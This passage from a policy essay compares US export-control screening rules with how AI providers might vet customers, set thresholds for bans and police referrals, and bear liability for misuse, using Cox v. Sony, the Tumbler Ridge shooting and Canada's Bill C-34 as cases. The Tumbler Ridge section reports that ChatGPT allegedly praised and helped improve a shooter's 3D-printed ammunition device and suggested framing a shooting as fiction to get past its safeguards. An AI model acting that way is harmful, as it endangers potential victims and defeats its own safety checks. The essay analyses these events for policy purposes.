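| Ground for listing | Officials could not confirm that the buyer is genuine and reliable | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the firm has acted or may act against US security or foreign policy interests |
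| Effect | Sellers lose the use of licence exceptions and need a signed statement from the buyer for exports that require no licence | Sellers need a licence for some or all goods, and officials often presume they will refuse it |
| Way off the list | BIS confirms that the buyer is genuine, usually by completing a check | A committee of several government departments agrees unanimously |

A firm on the Unverified List has only failed to show that it is a legitimate buyer, and it can still buy many goods if it signs a statement about their use. The Entity List is much harsher. BIS reports that between April and December 2025 it granted only 16 new licences for exports to companies on that list, mostly in unusual situations such as winding down a business.

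Even so, the Entity List requires far less than proof of a violation. The regulations require "specific and articulable facts", the standard that justified only a brief police stop in *Terry v. Ohio*, though an Entity List restriction has no end date. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* notes that BIS may list foreign companies involved in certain kinds of AI training even if they have violated no export regulation.

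A firm can also move from the milder list to the harsher one through no fault of its own. In October 2022, BIS announced that it would start to put a buyer on the Unverified List if a foreign government blocked a check for 60 days, and start to move the buyer to the Entity List after another 60 days. BIS adopted the policy to give governments a reason to cooperate, but an honest company may be unable to persuade its own government to admit American inspectors.

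A firm that wants to leave the Entity List must write to the committee and explain why it should be removed. The committee includes the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. It can add a firm by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a firm on the list even if the others want to remove it. The firm cannot appeal the committee's decision within the Commerce Department.

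Removal can still happen quickly. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (November 2025) reported that one Chinese entity had come off the Entity List and that Arrow Electronics, a large American components distributor, had won BIS's approval to resume normal business ten days after taking action. A small firm without Washington lawyers would probably find this harder.

An AI provider could usefully borrow the separation between the lists. An account the provider can't verify would lose only the most dangerous capabilities. Only specific evidence about the customer would put the whole account at risk. The provider should not copy the voting rule, because it makes removing a mistaken listing harder than adding one.

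### Remote access to AI chips

Export rules traditionally covered goods that crossed a border. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced AI chip could still rent one over the internet from a Malaysian data center. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power this way was not an export.

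A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, largely closes this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the export regulations (15 CFR). It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the seller has knowledge that they will go into a data center that supplies a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau will consider applications case by case.

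A "significant" volume means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the number of bits it handles in each operation. Nvidia's H100 AI chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators must add up the computing power they supply from data centers they have linked to work as one, so a company that rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites would exceed the threshold.

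The seller needs knowledge only of the situation at the time of the sale, but if a data center later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence. Data centers that were already doing so when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one, or they "face future export restrictions". The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

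The ownership test is older than this rule. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describes guidance from May 2026 in which BIS confirmed that sellers had needed a licence since November 2023 to ship such chips to Chinese-owned companies, even those in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. The test depends on where the parent company has its headquarters, which a seller must find out before shipping.

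Under these tests, the seller needs evidence only about ownership and quantity, not about whether the customer has done anything harmful, because the government has decided that certain companies should not have large amounts of advanced computing power. The rule regulates chips and the computing power they supply, and it doesn't specify how sure an AI provider must be before closing an account. Its 90-day period is still a useful model because it treats a service that customers already depend on differently from a new sale.

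### When listed firms own half the shares

In September 2025, BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended a listed firm's Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed firms together owned at least 50%, directly or indirectly. If one listed firm owned 30% of a company and another owned 25%, the company was covered, although neither firm controlled it. If the owners faced different restrictions, the strictest applied.

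The rule is not currently in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it in November 2025 for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Until then, the Entity List restricts the named firms and any branches that are legally part of them, but not every company they own. A listed firm's subsidiary can still be a red flag if it might pass goods to its parent.

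Under the affiliates rule, a seller that knew a listed firm owned part of a buyer had to find out how much. If it couldn't, it had to get a licence, so an unknown share counted against the buyer almost as much as a majority share did. Foley Hoag warned that no service has complete ownership records for every private company, and probably none ever will. Buyers may also refuse to name their owners for privacy reasons. Liability was strict, so a seller could be liable without intending to break the rule.

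An affiliate covered only because of its owner's listing could ask BIS for an exemption, but it had to make the request itself.

### Holding back access until a customer explains

Like an exporter, an AI provider can respond to a red flag by asking questions, and an unexplained flag justifies withholding something. The provider should withhold much less than access to the whole account.

Suppose a software company registered in Singapore has used a provider's model for a year to run customer-service tools. Its requests about flaws in industrial software then rise from 50 a week to 4,000. Public records show that 60% of its shares belong to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, but not who owns the holding company. The software company could be trying to attack factories, or it could have won a contract to test a factory's systems.

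The provider refuses further requests about industrial software and leaves the customer-service tools running. It then asks who owns the holding company, what the new project is and who authorised it. The customer could answer with a shareholder register, a redacted contract and the name of someone at the factory who can confirm the work. If a client has forbidden it to share the contract, a letter from an outside lawyer might be enough.

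Suppose 10 of every 100 customers with these flags are misusers, and that 80% of the innocent customers give a convincing explanation while 20% of the misusers invent one.

| | Innocent customers | Misusers | Share who are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the questions | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Gave a convincing explanation | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| Gave no convincing explanation | 18 | 8 | 31% |

Suppose the partial block does an innocent company 0.2 units of harm and prevents 60% of the 9 units of harm a misuser would do. By the threshold formula, the block is justified if the probability that the customer is a misuser is above about 3.6%. The provider is right to impose it while waiting for answers, lift it for customers who explain themselves, and keep it for those who don't.

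If closing the account would do 20 units of harm to an innocent company, because its own product depends on the model, the provider should be about 85% sure before it goes beyond the partial block. An unexplained flag makes it only 31% sure. An exporter doesn't have to distinguish between a partial block and a full cutoff, because it can usually only refuse the order.

The result depends heavily on how many honest customers can answer. If only 40% could, because their records are poor or their investors insist on secrecy, just 13% of those who failed to explain themselves would be misusers. The provider should therefore say which flag it is asking about and request things an honest customer is likely to have.

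The US government has proposed something similar for cloud companies, which rent out computing power. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would require them to form "a reasonable belief" about the identity of each foreign customer. Each company would have to decide in advance what a customer may do during the checks, such as use the account with restricted permissions or closer monitoring. It would also have to decide when to close the account if the checks fail, and how to offer redress. The proposal concerns identity rather than misuse, but AI providers could use the same sequence for both.

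Customers who cooperate also need some assurance that the matter is settled. BIS's 2004 proposal included a "safe harbor" for sellers that reported a red flag and its explanation before shipping. If BIS agreed with the explanation, or said it would not respond, it would not punish the seller over that flag, provided the seller had told the whole truth. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. Companies called the process too complex, and some said applying for a licence would probably be faster. An AI provider could offer a simpler version: a customer describes a sensitive project before it starts, and the provider agrees not to treat the expected requests as suspicious. The provider would have to reply within days, because a 45-day wait would in effect suspend the customer.

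### Anthropic's ownership rule and the fake accounts

In September 2025, Anthropic tightened its restrictions on countries it does not serve, such as China, by barring companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered there. Anthropic argued that those countries' governments could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if they operated abroad.

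This adds a separate question about who owns the company in Singapore. If its holding company belongs to a Chinese firm, Anthropic's rule would exclude the company even if the factory confirmed that the testing was legitimate. If a family in Singapore owns it, the ownership question is settled, but the surge still needs an explanation. The provider should not treat unclear ownership as evidence that someone is planning an attack, or a suspicious request as evidence of who owns the company.

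An ownership rule also works only if customers tell the truth about who they are. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It said the accounts had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies could train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was distilling American models.

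By Anthropic's figures, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a keen ordinary user could reach in a few months. As with the Russian accounts behind the supposed think tank, many of the requests would have looked harmless on their own. Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and reports from other firms. Evidence about how the accounts behaved together therefore showed who was behind them, which their registration details had hidden.

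When the red flag is that 24,000 customers may be fake, the provider gains little by asking about their plans, because one operator could write all the replies. It could instead ask each customer to prove their identity, which would be hard for someone running thousands of invented people but fairly easy for most real customers. Anyone who couldn't produce an accepted document would still need another way to respond, such as a video call with staff.

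### Limits of the comparison

BIS can get answers partly because it has state power. It can send an officer from an embassy, and in fiscal year 2025 it detained 705 shipments and seized 232. According to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*, a check that officials can't complete also affects the exporter's ability to ship, so the seller has a reason to press its customer to cooperate. An AI provider can ask for documents but has no right to enter a customer's office. It also can't refer a hard case to a licensing authority, as an exporter can, so it must make the final decision itself.

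But a provider usually has much better evidence of how its product is used. An exporter may never learn what happened to a laser after it left the port, whereas a provider usually has the customer's requests and the model's answers. It should look at those before it demands paperwork. If the 4,000 requests all concern a training exercise that anyone can find online, the provider may not need to question the company at all. A provider that has agreed not to keep these records doesn't have this advantage.

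Pausing a customer's access also interrupts something they are already using, whereas holding back a shipment delays something the buyer doesn't have yet. But a provider can let a customer continue and cut them off next week if their answers are poor, while a seller can't take back a machine it has shipped. The provider can therefore leave low-risk uses open during an inquiry, as long as it refuses dangerous requests.

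Continuous use also keeps raising flags. If new contracts and product launches cause an innocent surge in use in 5% of weeks, a customer will face questions two or three times a year. The provider should record the customer's explanations so that the same project doesn't raise the same flag again. But a project can change, and the remote-access rule sensibly requires a new licence when a data center changes what it does with its chips.

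Ownership tests are most open to criticism when they replace evidence of conduct. Suppose that 1% of Chinese-owned customers would pass a model's help to a weapons programme, against 0.1% of other customers. Chinese-owned customers would be ten times as likely to misuse the model this way, but a ban on them would still exclude 99 innocent customers for each guilty one. That could be justified for help with an extremely dangerous weapon, where the threshold for cutting off a customer is far below 1%, but it would be hard to justify for customer-service software.

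The argument about compulsion is stronger because it doesn't depend on the customer being dishonest. Even a well-meaning company may have to hand over its data if its government demands it. This risk comes from a law and a parent company rather than from anything the customer has done, so evidence of good conduct can't rule it out. But the argument applies only to ownership and control, and gives a provider no reason to suspect an employee because of a Chinese name or passport.

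Ownership rules can also change for reasons unrelated to the customer. The US suspended the affiliates rule after trade talks with China, according to Caixin's English headline. A subsidiary half-owned by a listed firm could therefore need a licence in October 2025 but not in December, even though its conduct had not changed. If a provider closes an account under such a rule, it should record ownership as the reason so that nobody later mistakes the closure for a finding of misuse.

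## Liability and the temptation not to look for misuse

A provider can only question a customer about red flags it has seen, and it will see very few if it doesn't monitor its customers. If companies are liable mainly for dangers they knew about, a company may save money by not finding out.

### When ignorance is cheaper

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone will seriously misuse a provider's model, for example to plan an attack. If the provider flagged the user and then did too little, it owes the victims 100. If it never looked, it owes only 10, because nobody can show that it ignored a warning. Looking for misuse costs 0.1 a year and stops 80% of cases.

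| | Never looks | Looks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of looking | 0 | 0.1 |
| Chance that an attack goes ahead | 1% | 0.2% |
| Liability if it does | 10 | 100 |
| Average total cost to the provider | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Looking for misuse prevents four out of five attacks but costs the provider three times as much as not looking. Society is better off when the provider looks. If an attack does 100 units of harm, looking reduces the average harm plus the cost of looking from 1 unit to 0.3. Looking would be cheaper for the provider too only if liability for never looking exceeded 30 units.

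The example is unfavorable to looking because it assumes that the provider had flagged every attacker it failed to stop. If the detector had missed half of those attackers, and each missed attacker cost the provider only 10, looking would cost 0.21 on average, which is still twice the cost of not looking.

American law on child abuse material gives providers a similar choice. They must report material they know about, but the statute (18 U.S.C. 2258A) doesn't require them to search for it. OpenAI and Anthropic search anyway, so reputation and conscience clearly influence them too. But matching a file's fingerprint takes little work and is rarely wrong. Providers have a stronger temptation not to read conversations for signs of violence, because that takes much more work and is often inconclusive.

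A heavy penalty for ignored warnings also lowers the amount of proof a provider wants before a ban. Suppose a flagged customer brings in 0.5 in profit, and the provider will owe 100 if it keeps the account and the customer carries out an attack. The provider saves money by closing the account whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 0.5%. If a wrongful ban would cost the customer 5 and a justified one would prevent all 100 units of harm, the threshold formula gives 5/105, or about 4.8%. The provider bans at roughly a tenth of the right probability because its contract lets it ignore most of the customer's loss.

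### Wilful blindness

Export rules treat wilful avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it, and the U.S. Supreme Court applied a similar idea to patents in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying, and he found no problem. The Court held that a jury could treat Pentalpha as having known that it was infringing. Under the Court's test, a defendant is wilfully blind if it

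1. believes there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
2. takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

A defendant who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless, which is not enough.

Suppose a sales manager expects the flags on a profitable customer to reveal fraud, so she tells the provider's reviewers not to open them. Her expectation and her instruction meet both parts of the test. A provider that has never built a detector is much harder to hold liable. It can be practically certain that some of its millions of customers commit fraud, but it has no belief about any particular one, and failing to build something may not count as a deliberate action. If a provider switched its detector off after an alarming first week, the outcome would probably depend on what its engineers wrote to each other about why.

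The doctrine therefore applies to companies that notice signs of a problem and choose not to investigate, but it does little about companies that arrange from the start never to see such signs, which is the cheaper strategy in the example.

### Cox v. Sony

*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided in March 2026, concerned an internet provider that received some 163,000 notices over about two years that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for it. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

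All nine justices voted to reverse that verdict. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains, the Court held that a company is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended the infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent by showing that the company induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve a particular subscriber while knowing that they would go on infringing isn't enough to prove intent.

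The ruling has some merit for customers. Each notice was an accusation by a copyright owner, and everyone in a family or café may share one internet connection, much as many end users share one API key. A company that could lose $1 billion for keeping accused subscribers would have a strong reason to cut off whole households on accusation alone.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent but objected that the majority's rule was too broad. Since 1998, a copyright statute has protected internet companies from liability for their users' infringement if, among other things, they reasonably carry out a policy of terminating repeat infringers' accounts. Sotomayor warned that internet providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability" and so have little reason to keep meeting those conditions.

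Her warning fits the example. If liability falls to zero both for ignored warnings and for never looking, knowing about misuse no longer adds to the provider's liability. But looking still costs 0.1 and now saves nothing, so the provider still won't look.

The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make copyright suits against AI companies harder to win. It is much less clear whether it would help a provider whose customer injures someone. The Copyright Act doesn't explicitly address liability for other people's infringement, and the majority was reluctant to extend that liability beyond the Court's own precedents. Suits over injuries usually rely on state negligence law, under which a company can be liable for failing to take reasonable care, without proof of intent. An injured person may also be suing over what the model wrote, whereas Cox only carried its subscribers' data.

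One precedent weighs against drawing the line at physical harm. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies for letting the group use their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, partly because the companies had treated the group like any other user and had no evident duty to remove it. The decision also depended on a federal statute about aiding terrorists, and it does not settle how a state court would rule on a company that had singled out one user as dangerous.

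### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations involving gun violence, and its staff reviewed the account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the review considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the matter to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" of the kind its referral threshold required.

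The user opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed this one.

On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and gave it to the police.

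People inside OpenAI may have disagreed about whether to go to the police. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026) describes employees debating this before the company's leadership decided against it. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

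O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February, described looser criteria for referral, which no longer require the user to have mentioned a target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

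OpenAI had begun refining its criteria several months before the letter, so some of this work probably predates the killings. The letter doesn't say whether the company reviewed the accounts it had banned under the older criteria again. A provider that lowers its threshold for referral should recheck its earlier bans, at least the recent ones that nearly met the old threshold. There would be few of these, and someone has already read them.

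The June decision is easy to judge too harshly in hindsight. According to 620 CKRM, Laidlaw, an expert, thought a reporting duty should be considered but didn't want people to see the case as an easy one that OpenAI had simply overlooked. OpenAI doesn't publish how many accounts it bans for violent content or how many of those it would report to the police under the new criteria. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the looser criteria flag a few dangerous people or thousands of harmless ones.

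### The lawsuits

Families of the victims filed the first seven suits in California, where OpenAI is based. In September 2026, Chiang reported 30 more from school staff and students (*OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then sued as well. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). By mid-November there were 41 suits.

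OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. According to a motion quoted in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the cases raise questions about the province's policing, mental-health treatment, firearms rules and schools. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California.

On 18 November, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits on two further grounds. They argued that they had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games.

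Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, bases his argument for a duty on psychotherapy law. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. Stacey says ChatGPT acted as a therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

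The comparison with therapists is also weak because a provider can more easily avoid learning of a threat. Therapists have to listen to their patients, so they have only a limited chance to avoid a duty that begins when they learn of a threat, but a provider can run a chatbot for years without any person reading a conversation. If courts applied the therapist's duty only to providers whose staff had read the threat, reading conversations would increase a company's risk of liability.

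On 3 December, the judge ordered that most of the chat logs be released on 8 December. She rejected OpenAI's request to seal all of them but let the parties propose a way to keep conversations about weapons and explosives sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable.

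### Why banning and referral need different standards

In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to ban a user and whether to refer the case. The ban required evidence that the user had broken a rule, which the text of the conversations could supply. The decision about referral depended on a prediction of what the user would do away from the computer. OpenAI still makes the two decisions separately, and it doesn't refer most of the users it bans for violence.

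The mistakes also do different amounts of harm. Suppose a wrongful ban does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful referral to the police does 5, because officers may turn up at the home of a frightened, innocent person. A shooting would do 10,000. Suppose also that a referral would prevent a fifth of that harm on average, and a ban only a thousandth, because a shooter doesn't need a chatbot.

| Action | Harm if the user is innocent | Harm prevented if not | Threshold |
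|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Police referral | 5 | 2,000 | 0.25% |

Given these numbers, evidence too weak to justify a ban could justify a call to the police. Closing the account without telling anyone is the measure that does the least to prevent the shooting. It also leaves the provider unable to monitor the user, unless the provider can recognise their next account.

Even a threshold of 0.25% would not justify referring everyone who writes about violence. If 100,000 users a year break the rules on violent content and 10 of them go on to attack someone, the average risk is 0.01%. Referring them all would send the police after 9,999 harmless people for every attacker. The police would also have less time for each case, so they would prevent a smaller share of the harm and the threshold would rise. If a visit from armed officers did 100 units of harm to someone in a mental health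 crisis, the threshold would be almost 5%. To reach even 0.25%, a reviewer would need evidence about 25 times as likely to come from an attacker as from a harmless user, such as a named target or a photograph of a weapon.

OpenAI's threshold also required the danger to be imminent, which is separate from how probable it is. About eight months passed between the ban and the killings, so a reviewer in June who foresaw the attack could still have concluded that it was not imminent. Imminence makes sense as a test for an emergency call. For a slower danger, a provider could contact a police unit that handles threat assessments, and require less urgency before doing so.

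### Who took the blame

The claim that OpenAI should have warned the police depends on OpenAI having monitored its users. Its system raised a flag, its staff read the conversations, and the plaintiffs now cite what those staff allegedly recommended. A company that had never monitored its users would have had no warning to act on, so other providers could conclude that looking for misuse exposes them to liability.

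They would be drawing only part of the lesson, because the suits are also about what ChatGPT wrote. Mother Jones reported this fall that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device the shooter 3D-printed, advised her on improving it, and suggested ways around its own safeguards, such as presenting a mass shooting as fiction. In her December order, the judge called ChatGPT's responses to a user who described herself as a minor with mental health problems "a central issue in these cases". The Canadian Press gives these details.

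Not reading ChatGPT's answers would not have protected OpenAI from a claim about them. If courts hold providers responsible for dangerous answers whether or not anyone at the company saw them, a provider that never looks faces more liability and has less reason to avoid looking. Not looking would seem safer if a court ruled that OpenAI was liable only because its staff saw the danger and kept quiet.

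So far, public anger doesn't seem to have led OpenAI to look less for misuse. The company promised more detection and more referrals after the killings. It had little choice, since governments already knew that it monitored its users. A smaller company that has never built a monitoring system can decide not to build one without anyone noticing.

### How privacy promises limit what a provider knows

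Providers also have honest reasons not to look. A law firm may want a promise that nobody at the provider will read its clients' secrets, and zero data retention protects them better than a promise because it leaves nothing to read. Customers value this partly because a court can make a stored conversation public, as the December order on the shooter's logs shows.

A provider with no stored records can still check each request as it arrives, as OpenAI does for these customers, but it can't easily spot a pattern that builds up over weeks. The two questions about the town hall, asked two days apart, would seem unrelated and harmless. Victims also lose the evidence they need to show what the model produced.

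Whether such an arrangement amounts to deliberate ignorance depends on who gets it and why. It protects patients when a provider offers it to hospitals after checking who they are, and keeps its automatic filters running. But if a customer gets it soon after their first alarming flags, the provider is probably protecting itself. Providers could reduce suspicion by storing only requests that a filter flags as dangerous, deleting them after a fixed time, and stating this in the contract.

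Microsoft ran into the limits of such promises in 2025. In August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft began a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, published a statement to employees saying the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

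Smith said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He said the reviewers had not opened the ministry's stored content, because Microsoft protects its customers' privacy. They used the company's own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including those about the amount of storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

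Microsoft therefore acted without reading the calls or claiming to have confirmed the whole report. Because it ended only particular services and left others running, including its cybersecurity work for Israel, its decision was easier to defend on weaker evidence.

The case also shows that a privacy promise is a poor excuse for not investigating, because a provider's own bills and emails can reveal that a customer's usage doesn't fit its stated purpose. Microsoft had those records before August but acted on them only after journalists had found sources outside the company. Few newspapers will investigate a small firm that uses a model to run scams, so a provider that waits for the press will learn of very little misuse.

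### Protecting providers that search

Congress has tried before to remove the legal penalty for looking for misuse. In 1991, a federal court in New York held that CompuServe, an early online service, wasn't liable for defamatory material it had not reviewed. Four years later, a state court held that Prodigy, a rival, could be liable for a user's post, partly because it screened its message boards. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects services whether or not they moderate.

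Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service normally isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. Under Article 7, it doesn't lose this protection merely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and with care. Article 7 is limited, though, because what the search finds can still count as knowledge, and the service must then act quickly or lose the protection for that item. Article 7 also builds on rules about information that users supply, so the protection may not cover a chatbot's answer, which comes from the provider's own system.

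The incentive example shows how far such protection can go by itself.

| Rule | Cost to a provider that looks | Cost to one that never looks |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| No liability for a provider that looks | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Liability of 10 for both | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Liability of 100 for both | 0.3 | 1 |
| Original example, plus a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 3 for never looking | 0.3 | 0.4 |

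Even complete immunity for providers that look for misuse would only make their liability equal to that of providers that don't, and looking would still cost money. Immunity would also remove their reason to act on what they find, since a provider could flag an attacker, file the report and do nothing more without becoming liable.

Attaching conditions to legal protection can deal with the second problem. The copyright statute in *Cox* protected only companies that reasonably carried out a termination policy, and an appeals court had earlier denied Cox that protection because it had not done so. An AI provider could likewise earn protection from victims' claims by reviewing flags within a set time and recording why it acted or didn't. The protection shouldn't cover claims by customers whom the provider cut off carelessly, because a provider that could avoid both kinds of claims by banning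 customers would have little reason to care about proof.

### A duty to investigate, and a duty to monitor

A duty to follow up red flags, like the one for exporters, would stop a provider from dropping an inquiry for fear of what it might find. But the provider could still reduce the number of flags by making its detector less sensitive. The duty would work better if it also covered outside warnings, such as a victim's complaint, a press report or a notice from another AI company. It could cover unusual bills too. A provider would see all of these whether or not it monitored conversations.

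A minimum monitoring requirement goes further, because it applies to providers that would otherwise see nothing. In the last row of the table, an auditor inspects one provider in ten each year and fines any that doesn't look. A fine of more than 2 is enough to make such a provider choose to look, and the auditor can impose it without waiting for an attack.

An auditor can check a provider's monitoring without reading real customers' conversations. The auditor could open 50 test accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse and count how many the provider catches. The auditor should also open accounts that imitate novelists, toxicologists and security researchers, and count how many the provider wrongly suspends. If only the misuse accounts were scored, a provider could pass by suspending nearly everyone.

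There are serious objections to compulsory monitoring. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and crimes they have suffered, and some will stop if they know a company must scan for danger. EU law forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor on intermediary services. In the United States, a court might treat a provider that searches on government orders as a government agent. The Fourth Amendment would then apply to the search, and prosecutors could lose evidence they could have used if the provider had searched voluntarily. Monitoring would also cost a small provider far more per customer than it costs OpenAI.

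Some of these objections depend on what the law requires. A duty to run automatic filters for a few grave dangers is much less intrusive than a duty to have staff read conversations. Even so, when a danger is rare, most of the filters' flags for it will be false.

### Liability for failing to look

Courts could instead make providers pay for misuse they should have discovered. This would leave each provider free to choose its own methods, and it would cost nothing in years without an attack. The duty in *Tarasoff* was similar in that it also covered dangers a therapist should have recognised under professional standards. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient communicates a serious threat against an identifiable victim.

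A victim would have trouble proving that the provider would have stopped the attack if it had looked for misuse. In the example, looking fails to stop one attack in five, so the victim would have to show that theirs was one of the other four. That is nearly impossible if the provider kept no records. A court could presume that a reasonable search would have worked and let the provider prove otherwise, so that missing records hurt the company that chose not to keep them. This would be harsh on a provider that had good reasons for zero data retention, unless it could point to filters it was running at the time.

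Large damages would also encourage the overreaction described earlier, with providers banning customers over a 0.5% chance of misuse. Providers that are liable for failing to look should therefore also have to pay something for wrongful bans, such as refunds and compensation for proven losses. Otherwise they could protect themselves from lawsuits by banning innocent customers.

A moderate version needs much less money than the original example suggests. If a provider owed the same amount for an attack whether or not it had looked for misuse, looking would be cheaper than not looking once that amount exceeded 12.5. The provider would no longer be penalized for knowing about misuse, and its expected savings in liability would exceed the cost of the search.

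### Pending bills in Canada and the United States

In February 2026, Eby called for a consistent national threshold at which AI companies must report people who plan violence, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2026). But Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which Canada's federal government introduced on 10 June, does not require companies to report to the police or actively search for harmful content.

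Instead, chatbot companies would have to publish safety plans. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) explains that a plan must include the company's criteria, "if any", for telling the police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury, and how often the company told them about such content. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. That would embarrass OpenAI, but perhaps not a small, little-known company. In Government of British Columbia (2026), the province objects that the bill falls short of the "clear national reporting threshold" it had asked for.

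Another part of the bill makes it harder for a provider to remain unaware of misuse. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this requirement as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. To comply, a provider needs software that recognises such statements, even though the bill imposes no general duty to search for them. An interruption barely inconveniences a novelist flagged by mistake, so it can require much weaker evidence than a ban. It wouldn't help with a user who hides the intention, and it can happen without anyone at the company learning of the conversation.

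A new commission would audit companies' compliance. Penalties could reach 3% of worldwide revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater, and 5% or $20 million for offences such as defying the commission's orders. A company could defend itself by showing due diligence, which would reward providers that looked for misuse and kept records.

Opponents expect the penalties to make companies overreact. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and large fines will push AI companies to monitor more conversations and refer more of them to the police. That is plausible, since the bill punishes a company for doing too little about harmful content and sets no comparable penalty for a mistaken referral. The published statistics would at least show any surge in referrals. They would be more useful if companies also had to report how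 many referrals the police found justified.

The bill has moved slowly. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that Parliament would address AI safety in the fall, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill (The Canadian Press, *Parliament to address AI safety*, 2026). In late October, the second-reading debate was still to come (Griffin, *'Waiting too long'*, 2026). A pediatrician was still urging quick passage on 19 November (The Canadian Press, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026). Even after the bill passes, Torys expects a long wait, because the government must first set up the commission and write the regulations that decide which companies the law covers (*Bill C-34*, 2026).

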